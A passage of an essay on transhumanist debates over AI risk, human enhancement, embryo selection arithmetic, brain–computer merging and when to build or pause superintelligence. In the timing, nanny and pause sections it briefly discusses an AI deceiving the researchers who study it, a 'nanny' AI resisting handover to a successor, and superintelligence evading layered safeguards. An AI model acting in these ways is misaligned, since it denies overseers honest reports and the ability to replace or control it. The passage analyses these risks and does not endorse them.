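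Slow progress did much more damage. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by about 2010, and cited a prediction of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler. The period Joy had estimated ended in 2020. Scientists can now move single atoms, fold DNA into chosen shapes and make molecular motors, but by 2026 nobody had built a general assembler. This doesn't prove that Drexler's engineering was wrong. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson criticised some of Drexler's other work but thought that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, was likely to be very wrong.

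AI has advanced much further than nanotechnology, though the companies that built it were not trying to win Yudkowsky's race. If nanotechnology has only a small chance of arriving first, there is little reason to hurry AI. In the example with a 10 per cent chance, hurrying is justified only if it adds no more than 1.4 percentage points to the risk from AI. The argument can still work with another danger in place of nanotechnology, such as engineered diseases, but its supporters have to show that the new danger is large, that it will arrive before unhurried AI, and that AI would remove it.

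Drexler later turned to research on AI risk, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. This research includes Comprehensive AI Services, an approach in which many specialised systems do the work that others expect from a single superintelligent agent. He is no longer associated with the Foresight Institute.

The Foresight Institute had long been interested in AI. In 2001 its news site carried *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement from Yudkowsky, whom it listed as a senior associate. It also invited readers to a Singularity discussion group at Foresight's next gathering. By 2025 AI had become a large part of the institute's work. Its AI for Science & Safety programme offers researchers grants, office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, and supports projects including work on AI security and cooperation among many AI systems.

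## Human enhancement first or AI first

Bostrom argued that AI should come before human enhancement, with an exception for uploading, and many transhumanists thought the safest route to superintelligence started from human minds. They already wanted to be more intelligent for their own sake. They also hoped that intelligence amplification would produce people clever enough to make an AI benevolent, or to manage without one.

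### Building on people

Vinge discussed intelligence amplification in the 1993 talk that made the Singularity famous. He thought it would be much easier than AI because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. AI researchers have to work out what a mind is and then build one, while people working on enhancement only have to add to a mind that already works.

He used the term broadly, counting better networks and displays as amplification because he guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams that combined people and computers, and he wanted software that would help a committee think as one organism. He also suggested linking animal embryos to simulated neural structures, so that the brain could wire itself around the link as it grew.

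Vinge had hoped that human enhancement would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change themselves. After examining it, he was sure only that it might give humanity more options.

The safety argument for enhancing humans first is that a person who becomes more intelligent already has sympathy, a conscience and people to love, so nobody has to program these in. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, programmers copy ten parts of human values and leave out 235, whereas an enhanced human would start with all of them.

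Wei Dai added an argument about competence in *Some thoughts on singularity strategies*, a 2011 LessWrong post. He thought humans seemed just barely intelligent enough to build a superintelligence of any kind. A Friendly one is at least as hard to build, and probably much harder. It would be a surprising coincidence if both took the same ability, so humanity may be able to build a superintelligence but not a Friendly one. If building a Friendly AI takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, he wrote, there is little point in pushing for AI first. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 75 billion would score that high.

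Dai also thought that the risk of building an unFriendly AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because dull people cannot build an AI and brilliant ones would foresee the mistake. If so, a small improvement in intelligence could increase the risk by bringing more people up to the dangerous level, so he wanted a large one. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of John von Neumann's ability, while trying to delay all significant work on AI until they had grown up.

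One commenter objected that inventors need knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates. Humans built windmills and later space shuttles with much the same brains. Dai answered that accumulating knowledge takes time, and that the choice of strategy matters only if AI is possible within about a century, because otherwise enhancement or uploading will probably come first anyway.

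### Yudkowsky's price

Yudkowsky had considered enhancement before he specialised in AI. In late 1998 he called a seed AI "a quick kill". If that was not possible, he would work through increasingly sophisticated ways of raising intelligence, from software that pools people's recommendations to brain surgery.

On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations pursue human enhancement, and would give them all his ideas, if somebody put up at least $100 million a year and found a way round the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. He stayed with AI because he thought humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A reader later quoted the statement in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and asked whether he had written it before or after the change of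 mind described there.

The sum was a thousand times what he had budgeted in 2000 to start an AI project. Drug companies routinely spend more than $100 million on a single medicine, so the figure was not necessarily a polite refusal. Enhancement also faces an obstacle that medicines don't, because regulators weigh a treatment's risks against the disease it treats, and enhancing an ordinary mind doesn't treat a disease. Since 2015, the United States Congress has also barred the FDA from considering trials of embryos with edited genes.

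Even with money and permission, the biology of human enhancement would remain difficult. In November 2001 the philosopher Mark Walker told the Extropians that genetic engineering was something "we could start right after lunch", given resources and political will. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Intelligence enhancement*, replied that people could alter DNA only in the sense that they could alter ones and zeros. Someone who can type any program still doesn't know which one would think. A programmer can also test a change in minutes, whereas a geneticist who alters an embryo has to wait for the child to grow up.

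Yudkowsky had raised another biological objection in an early essay, *Algernon's Law*, named after a fictional mouse that surgery makes brilliant for a short time. If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. The brain's resources are also "sticky", since a few million neurons that process sound cannot switch to vision on request. He therefore expected practical enhancement to be "specialisation", which strengthens one mental ability by taking neurons from others. A specialist might be a superb programmer but be worse at a skill needed to live with other people.

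The argument has gaps. Evolution favored traits that led to more surviving children when food was scarce and a baby's large head could kill the mother. A change that required too much food or made birth too dangerous then might be tolerable now. Intelligence also varies a great deal among healthy people, so there is room to raise it within the normal range without obvious harm.

By 2006 Yudkowsky was comparing the choice between AI and human enhancement to building a 747, which he thought would prove easier to do from scratch than by scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto it. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else got the chance, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a safe and powerful method of enhancement. But he would not slow down for them. He reasoned that waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier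 than enhancement, while his work would have done no harm if AI turned out to be far harder.

Dai disputed the claim that a Friendly AI project would do no harm. If unFriendly AI is about as hard to achieve as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, such a project takes money and talent from enhancement and has little chance of finishing in time. Its ideas may leak to less careful builders, its existence may spur them on, and it may produce an unFriendly AI itself. People also can't easily campaign to delay AI while they are trying to build one. Dai's reply has held up better than Yudkowsky's confidence, and Yudkowsky now agrees with much of it.

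### What embryo selection can do

Embryo selection is the form of enhancement closest to ordinary medicine. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, laboratory staff can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small average effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. Parents who want the most intelligent child then choose the embryo with the highest score.

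The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = m(n) × s

Here m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. Suppose the score accounts for a share v of the variation in IQ. Siblings have only half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so

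s = 15 × √(v/2)

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, modelled a future predictor with v at about one half, which makes s 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the expected gain is

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that selecting the best of ten embryos on common genetic variants could add at most about 9 IQ points. The predictors actually available at the end of the 2010s would have added about 2.5 points with the usual number of embryos.

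The best recent figure is a claim by Herasight, an American firm that scores embryos. A reader of Aporia Magazine reported that the firm's online calculator gives a gain of about 7 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos. That implies a spread of 4.55 points in the embryos' predicted IQs and a predictor that accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in IQ.

| Embryos | m(n) | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's model | Gain implied by Herasight's figure |
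|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.4 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, and many women cannot produce even ten. The figures also assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which it often doesn't. The second-best of ten gains only about 4.6 IQ points by Herasight's numbers. Most parents don't choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight. They also care about the risk of disease.

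A gain of 7 IQ points from embryo selection is small compared with superintelligence, but it has a larger effect at the top of the range. About 0.135 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. If the average rises by 7 points and the spread stays the same, the share becomes about 0.57 per cent, more than four times as many. Even so, 10,000 American families selecting embryos each year would add little to the national total. They would have about 57 such children instead of 14, while nearly 5,000 are already born in the country each year.

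The time enhancement takes is a worse problem. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 turns 20 in 2046. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter cites the rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in a field without ten years of effort. A gifted teenager could start early, but AI researchers would not wait. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

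They thought that a further technology could change this. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way of fitting several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up:

1. Researchers choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. They grow stem cells from these embryos and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
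4. They repeat the cycle, and parents have a child only from the last round.

In theory, iterated embryo selection could raise intelligence by several standard deviations, beyond anyone who has ever lived. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) called it perhaps the only kind of amplification, apart from uploading, strong enough to change the odds of getting Friendly AI first. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but by 2026 nobody had done the same with humans. Children born after the last round of selection would still need 20 years to grow up.

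### Whether enhanced people would stay kind

Vinge gave the main objection to his own hope. One of his readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and enhancement would give such minds more power. Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Such a creature may be possible, but somebody would have to know how to build it, and enhancement was supposed to solve that problem.

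High intelligence within the human range does little to prevent terrible judgement. Von Neumann, whom Dai used as his standard of genius, helped design the atomic bomb and, by several accounts, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A commenter on Dai's post observed that getting brilliant people to reduce the risk from AI is "itself an alignment problem", since they might decide to speed AI up or ignore it.

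Dai expected enhanced humans to choose better because they would see the danger more clearly and find Friendly AI less difficult, so they would be less tempted to skip it. But seeing the danger may not be enough. OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence even though Sam Altman, who runs the company, has said that the bad outcome is "lights out for all of us", as Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) recalls.

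MIRI worried that if iterated embryo selection produced a large generation of brilliant researchers, they might speed up AI in general more than Friendly AI, because the work of making AI more capable is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it Friendly. The institute left open whether this would outweigh the benefit of a wiser humanity.

How much kindness survives enhancement probably depends on how radical the enhancement is. Embryo selection produces people within the familiar human range. Many people already have an IQ of 150, and they are not noticeably crueller than others. Radical enhancement has no such track record, and a surgeon who rebuilds the parts of the brain used for reasoning could damage those used for caring about others without the surgeon or the patient noticing. Even a perfect operation would leave open Vinge's question of what fellow-feeling a mind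 that has grown vastly greater can have with the person it used to be.

Enhanced people would have some safeguards that the first superintelligence might lack. They would become more intelligent in stages, there could be thousands of them, and other people could watch how they behaved before taking enhancement further. One person with a secret and very powerful method of enhancement would have none of these advantages over an AI.

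### Merging with machines

Some transhumanists, most famously Kurzweil, refused to choose between enhancing people and building AI because they expected the two to merge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and let neurons communicate with computers. People would think partly with machines, and by about 2045 the machine part of their thinking would far exceed the biological part.

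He therefore worried less than Yudkowsky about machines turning on people. He discussed Friendly AI in the book, but doubted that any purely technical safeguard would work, since a greater intelligence could always get round measures designed by a lesser one. Instead he wanted society to practise liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, so that AI would pick up these values as it grew out of that society and into people's bodies. He admitted that this proposal was vague.

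In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity and predicted that brains would be connected to computers in the 2030s. He was more specific about safety than before, and separated deliberate misuse from two technical failures, in which programmers give an AI a goal that doesn't match what they want, or the AI learns a different goal from the one they gave it. He described research on both failures, including having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He remained optimistic and still expected AI to be part of humanity instead of its rival.

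Capable AI has arrived before the connection he needed. By 2026 such systems ran in data centres and people used them through screens, but nobody had robots in their capillaries to link their brains to AI. If superintelligence also arrives before that link, the prospect of merging later cannot make it safe.

Altman gave a more anxious version in his 2017 blog post "The Merge". He argued that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so people and AI should become "one team". Humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it, which he called probably the best case. The merge could take forms ranging from electrodes in the brain to becoming very close friends with a chatbot. A year earlier he had told *The New Yorker* that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

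Truthdig calls this "pro-extinctionist", arguing that digital people would no longer be human and that everybody who declined would be enslaved or die out. This goes further than what Altman said. He presented slavery as a danger to avoid, and a person with electrodes in his brain is still human. The article's concern about who would get to merge is better founded, since the owners of the technology would decide.

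Elon Musk had similar reasons for founding Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, in 2016. He argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind unless they could join it. The obstacle he saw was slow communication, since people take in a great deal through their eyes but answer with two thumbs on a phone. In his view, a fast link would let AI act as an extension of each person's will, and if everybody had one, no company or government could keep the power for itself.

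Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The paralysed patient learned to control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, a little slower than a healthy person with a mouse. In 1993 Vinge had imagined 100 bits per second as a modest first step for stroke patients. But a faster link may not help as much as Musk hopes, because the brain itself may be the bottleneck. The Caltech biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act deliberately at only about 10 bits per second.

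#### What the human part would add

Kurzweil's own figures supply the strongest objection to relying on a merger. In the early 2000s he put the capacity of all human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second and pointed out that it would be the same in 50 years. He thought machines had about a millionth of that capacity, and that theirs doubled every year. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so machines would match humanity in 20 years. Ten years later, brains would supply

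1 ÷ (1 + 2^10) ≈ 0.1 per cent

of the total, and after another ten years about a millionth. A merged mind that competed with pure machines would gain almost nothing from its biological part, and waiting for that part would slow it down.

Chess has provided a small test of human–computer teams. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match between such teams in 1998, five years after Vinge had proposed admitting them to tournaments. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters in an online tournament open to these teams. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules the best one is usually making a mistake.

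A believer in merging can answer that people need to contribute only the goals, not the calculation, just as a factory owner need not be stronger than the machines. But this works only if the machine part faithfully pursues what the human part wants, even when it could easily do otherwise. Someone has to build it that way, so merging still requires solving the problem of benevolent AI. Merging might still help if a close link let an AI learn what people care about in much more detail than they can put into words.

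### Enhancement as a reason to stop AI

In 2006 Yudkowsky said it would be difficult to persuade him to slow AI development for the sake of human enhancement, but by 2025 he wanted the whole world to halt it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that some of them could solve the alignment problem where everyone else had failed. This proposal is close to Dai's 2011 plan.

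Enhancing humans before building advanced AI makes more sense if AI development is halted. Yudkowsky's main objection to enhancement was that AI would get there first, and a halt removes that objection. He had also argued that building AI would be easier than enhancing humans, as building a 747 is easier than improving a bird. Developers did find it easier, but in his view they don't know how to control what they build, so the comparison no longer counts against enhancement.

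Several people now work on enhancement for this reason. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, published a survey in 2024 of methods for strongly amplifying human intelligence. He compared gene editing, embryo selection, brain implants and drugs by how much they might achieve and how soon, and thought reproductive methods were the most promising. He then started the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic technologies that parents could use.

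In December 2023 two LessWrong writers, GeneSmith and kman, proposed editing genes in the brains of living adults to avoid the wait for children to grow up. Tiny fatty particles would bring neurons the gene editors that would change hundreds of variants linked to intelligence. If it worked, existing AI safety researchers could benefit within years. But many of those variants probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in adults might do little. The editors would also have to reach billions of cells without making dangerous errors. By early 2025 GeneSmith was writing mainly about embryos.

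Uploading could save even more time, though nobody can yet upload even a mouse. A commenter on *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* suggested aiming to be the first to run an uploaded team of Friendly AI researchers at high speed. At a thousand times normal speed, the team would do 20 years' work in about a week. It could start without a new theory of human values, but its members could still go mad or decide to keep their power.

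These plans all require halting work on superintelligence for as long as the enhancement method takes. If iterated embryo selection needed 10 years of research and the children then needed 25 years to grow up and learn the field, work could not safely resume for 35 years, plus the time they needed to solve the problem. Enhancement that works on adults would shorten the wait considerably, but the methods that look most likely to work begin with embryos.

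## Whether to hurry or to wait

Halting AI for 35 years would allow time to raise a generation of enhanced researchers, but about 60 million people die each year, so at the present rate 2.1 billion would die during the halt. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, the halt would be among the deadliest decisions ever made. Transhumanists therefore argue about how fast to proceed as well as which technology should come first.

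### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. The argument for hurrying is that a superintelligence might cure every disease and restore old people to the health they had at 20. If it arrives a day later than it could have, the people who die that day miss the cure.

The argument appeals most to people who think death in old age is worth preventing, as most transhumanists do. Yudkowsky was drawn to it early. In his essay "Staring into the Singularity", he declared that he had had enough of a planet where 150,000 people died every day. The charter of his 1999 mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave no reason for wanting the Singularity "as fast as possible", and because it banned ethical debate, members could not offer one.

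Delaying superintelligence does harm for as long as people keep dying of things it could cure. Unlike the race with nanotechnology, this reason to hurry doesn't depend on a rival technology.

### The Proactionary Principle

Max More proposed a general rule for judging new technologies that takes into account what is lost by delaying them. In 2004 the Extropy Institute held a "Vital Progress Summit", where participants criticised the precautionary principle. One well-known version of the principle calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also requires the people who want to go ahead to show that the activity is safe.

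In *The Proactionary Principle*, More shifted the burden of proof to those who want restrictions. He complained that supporters of precaution imagine the worst a technology could do but assume that doing without it is harmless. If people had always reasoned this way, he thought, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He also argued that regulation can damage health, because restrictions slow economic growth and people in poorer countries tend to be less healthy.

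A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten principles, several of which bear on the losses caused by delay. Under these, decision-makers should estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and treat natural risks, including ageing, on the same basis as technological ones. Any restriction should be in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, and should include a trigger for reconsidering it later.

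Neither version mentions AI, and when applied to superintelligence, the rules can support either hurrying or waiting. More gave known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and immediate threats priority over distant ones. These rules put ageing, which already kills people, ahead of an AI takeover, which has not happened. But he also gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and he allowed restrictions where a harm is both severe and reasonably probable. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody could therefore use the Proactionary Principle to justify strict limits. Anyone who opposes a pause on these grounds must also think the danger is fairly low.

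More preferred "learning by acting" and wanted people to deal with a technology's bad effects by compensating the victims and repairing the damage instead of banning it. That works for a pesticide, but it can't work for a mistake that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate.

### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what looks like an even stronger case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23. Suppose that each of them lives for a century, which is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster then costs

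10^23 ÷ (3.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^13

possible lives, or about 30 trillion. Bostrom's figure for simulated people, who need far fewer resources, was about 10^29 per second.

He then drew the opposite conclusion. A utilitarian who wants to maximise the total amount of happiness has to consider the chance that humanity never settles the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes everything. If the resources last for D years, cutting the risk of extinction by Δ is worth a delay of at least

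Δ × D

If D is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, that comes to 10 million years. Bostrom wrote that a single percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". On this view, hurrying to save the 60 million people who will die next year would be a mistake if it increased the risk of extinction by even one part in a billion.

Not everyone thinks that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, which values the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would still be a disaster on this view, since it would take about 40 years of life from each person then alive. But he saw at least a 1 per cent chance that some of those people would live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps for billions of years. Someone who holds this view should therefore value speed as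 well as safety, and weigh the risk of existing people dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

### The sum for people alive now

By United Nations estimates, the world has about 8.2 billion people. If 60 million die in a year, the fraction is

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 per cent

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today. A year's delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by more, the people alive now should want the delay.

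The sum assumes that superintelligence would stop all deaths, for everyone, as soon as it arrives. If it could prevent only half of all deaths, or took years to reach the poor, fewer people would die because of a delay. The sum also counts all deaths equally, though most people who die in a given year are old and most victims of extinction would not be. This is reasonable if the cure would give everyone centuries of life, because an 80-year-old would then lose nearly as much by dying as a child, but less so if it would add only a decade. Future people are left out of the sum.

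A further correction matters when the danger is great. Some of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway if the AI had come sooner and killed everyone. If x is the risk of launching now, the reduction needed to justify a year's wait is about

0.0074 × (1 − x)

The figure is slightly above 0.73 per cent because those who die during the year cannot benefit from the safer launch.

| Risk of launching now | Reduction needed in a year, in percentage points | Share of the risk that a year's work must remove |
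|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.73 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.70 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.08% |

If the risk is 1 per cent, safety researchers would have to eliminate nearly three-quarters of it in a year to justify waiting, so waiting is probably not worthwhile. If the risk is 50 per cent, very slight progress would be enough. People who value present lives in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause because they disagree about the risk.

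### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people in his 2026 paper. He compared building superintelligence to surgery on a heart patient who will die without the operation, rather than to Russian roulette, as opponents often do. The surgery may kill the patient, but each day of delay also carries a risk, and these risks add up.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have such a low death rate that, if it never rose, they would live for about 1,400 years. If superintelligence could keep everyone that healthy, launching it increases life expectancy whenever

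(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit applies only if the alternative is never. When waiting makes the launch safer, a person should wait for as long as the safety gained is worth more than the lives lost. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

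(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, which he set at 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is r. If it removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. The waits that follow from this rule are:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 99% |
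|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 35.5 years |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 22.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, because the work will soon be done. If research is very slow and the risk is moderate, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

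The model exaggerates the harm of short delays. At a constant death rate of 1/40, about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as actually do. Bostrom chose that rate because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but in reality most of those deaths come later. If the same rule uses the actual current rate of 0.73 per cent, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes 20 years, compared with nine at the 1/40 rate. The right answer is probably between the two, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

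#### When to pause

Bostrom added that caring less about the distant future favours waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatience favours reaching it sooner. Aversion to gambling with one's life also favours waiting. He argued that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to hurry than healthy young people in rich countries, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster.

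Bostrom's most important refinement divides the wait into two parts. Before general AI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. His advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach general AI quickly and then deploy it slowly. He expected safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months of the second stage, then fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

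Much of the advice depends on the burst of progress, which is an assumption of the model. A system powerful enough to be worth studying might also be able to deceive the people studying it. In that case, studying the system in the first months could produce false confidence instead of safety, and time spent beforehand on weaker systems would be worth more than Bostrom supposed.

Bostrom also noted that if researchers could reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would harm people alive now less than waiting 10 years does today. This should interest the many transhumanists who want to work on ageing directly. He thought such a breakthrough more plausible if general AI is still decades away, but he gave no probability for it.

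#### How a pause could go wrong

Even a pause that would help in theory could do harm in practice. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. A ban with an exception for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If companies keep making better chips during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

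Bostrom most favored a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But that also makes it weak, because a developer only a few months ahead can pause for only a few months. An international ban could last longer, but Bostrom feared that a regime strict enough to stop everyone might become totalitarian.

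In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called Bostrom's paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair description of Bostrom's view that general AI should, in many of his scenarios, be reached sooner than it otherwise would be, but a less fair one of his advice on deployment.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the paper as a "striking evolution" from the caution of Bostrom's 2014 book. His reasoning about existing people has changed less than this suggests, since he had already written in 2003 that they need speed as well as safety. The difference is that the 2026 calculation omits the analysis of future generations that led him to put safety first in 2003. In the forum version, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he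 had planned to analyse the timing for future generations too but had left this for later work, "which might never get done".

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed using a machine to enforce the delay. He mentioned an "AGI Nanny" in his 2010 reply to the Singularity Institute and devoted an essay to it the following year. He described a "powerful yet limited" general AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a Singularity that would probably go well. Meanwhile, it would limit progress to what More had called a Surge.

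Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, took up the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity happened in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that humans or human-level AIs had decided against it. Goertzel offered the nanny, a mildly superhuman AI, as one plausible way for this to happen. It could either postpone the Singularity or prevent it for ever.

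The nanny would have access to a worldwide surveillance network and control of the world's robots, with built-in inhibitions against modifying itself. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI*, it should also prevent any technological development that would hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people prompt it to, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

Luke Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. The handover is one example, because a machine whose goal is to keep the planet safe has a reason to stay in charge if it expects its successor to do the job worse. To make it step down, its builders must solve the problem Yudkowsky had tried to solve with uncertain supergoals.

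Goertzel could answer that the nanny needs to understand less than a full Friendly AI, because it only has to keep the peace for a few decades, while a Friendly AI might have to decide what humanity should become. But even keeping the peace requires judgement about which research is dangerous and how much force to use against the people doing it. Those who set the rules would in effect govern the world. A nanny would also restrict people far more tightly than the government controls on AI research that Goertzel later opposed. He accepted that building one would be risky, but suggested it might be a necessary evil.

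If an AI nanny used its abilities to improve medicine, however, fewer people would die during the delay than under a human ban that also stopped AI from helping with research on disease.

### Where transhumanists stand on a pause

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the Extropians list, debated AI online. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, criticised public debate for narrowing to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". It presented Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt and More as favouring progress through informed risk-taking, in line with his Proactionary Principle.

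Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recounts the debate. Its writer, who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that More stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI, which could prevent the "extinction" of every living person through ageing. Calling these deaths "extinction" makes them sound like the end of humanity, even though the descendants of the people who died would still be here. The difference may matter little to someone who counts only existing people, but when Bostrom wrote *Astronomical Waste*, he thought it was almost the only thing that mattered.

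Yudkowsky's opponents also recommended a "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch failures the others miss. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. This works well against accidents. But a superintelligence trying to get past the safeguards would look for a route through all of them, so their failures would not be independent.

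Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied a ban. He said he would count it as a success if humanity survived, even if the policy led to a conventional war. In their book, he and Soares propose a ban with no time limit. Bostrom summarises it as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want people to build superintelligence, but only after a very long delay.

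Their position doesn't require them to value present lives any less than More does. They regard disaster as almost certain. If the chance is 99 per cent, launching at once gives the average person an expected

0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years

of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Even on Bostrom's generous assumptions, such a person should refuse. If safety research removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the model would recommend waiting 35.5 years, about as long as the enhancement plan would take.

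The British futurist David Wood also writes with urgency, but the task he considers urgent is agreeing on principles for managing AI. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022), repeats that there is "no time to lose". Wood thought general AI was more likely to arrive some time before 2050 than as early as 2030, but that nobody could rule out the earlier date. He also expected the world to take years to adopt any principles, as it had with climate change.

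Wood gave a good reason to distrust both early and late forecasts. If AI still lacks seven human abilities and researchers have a promising way to supply one, they might fail, they might succeed and have six left, or they might find that the same advance supplies several others. Since nobody knows how closely the abilities are connected, nobody can tell how much time is left. His argument supports preparing now, whether or not one also wants to slow AI down.

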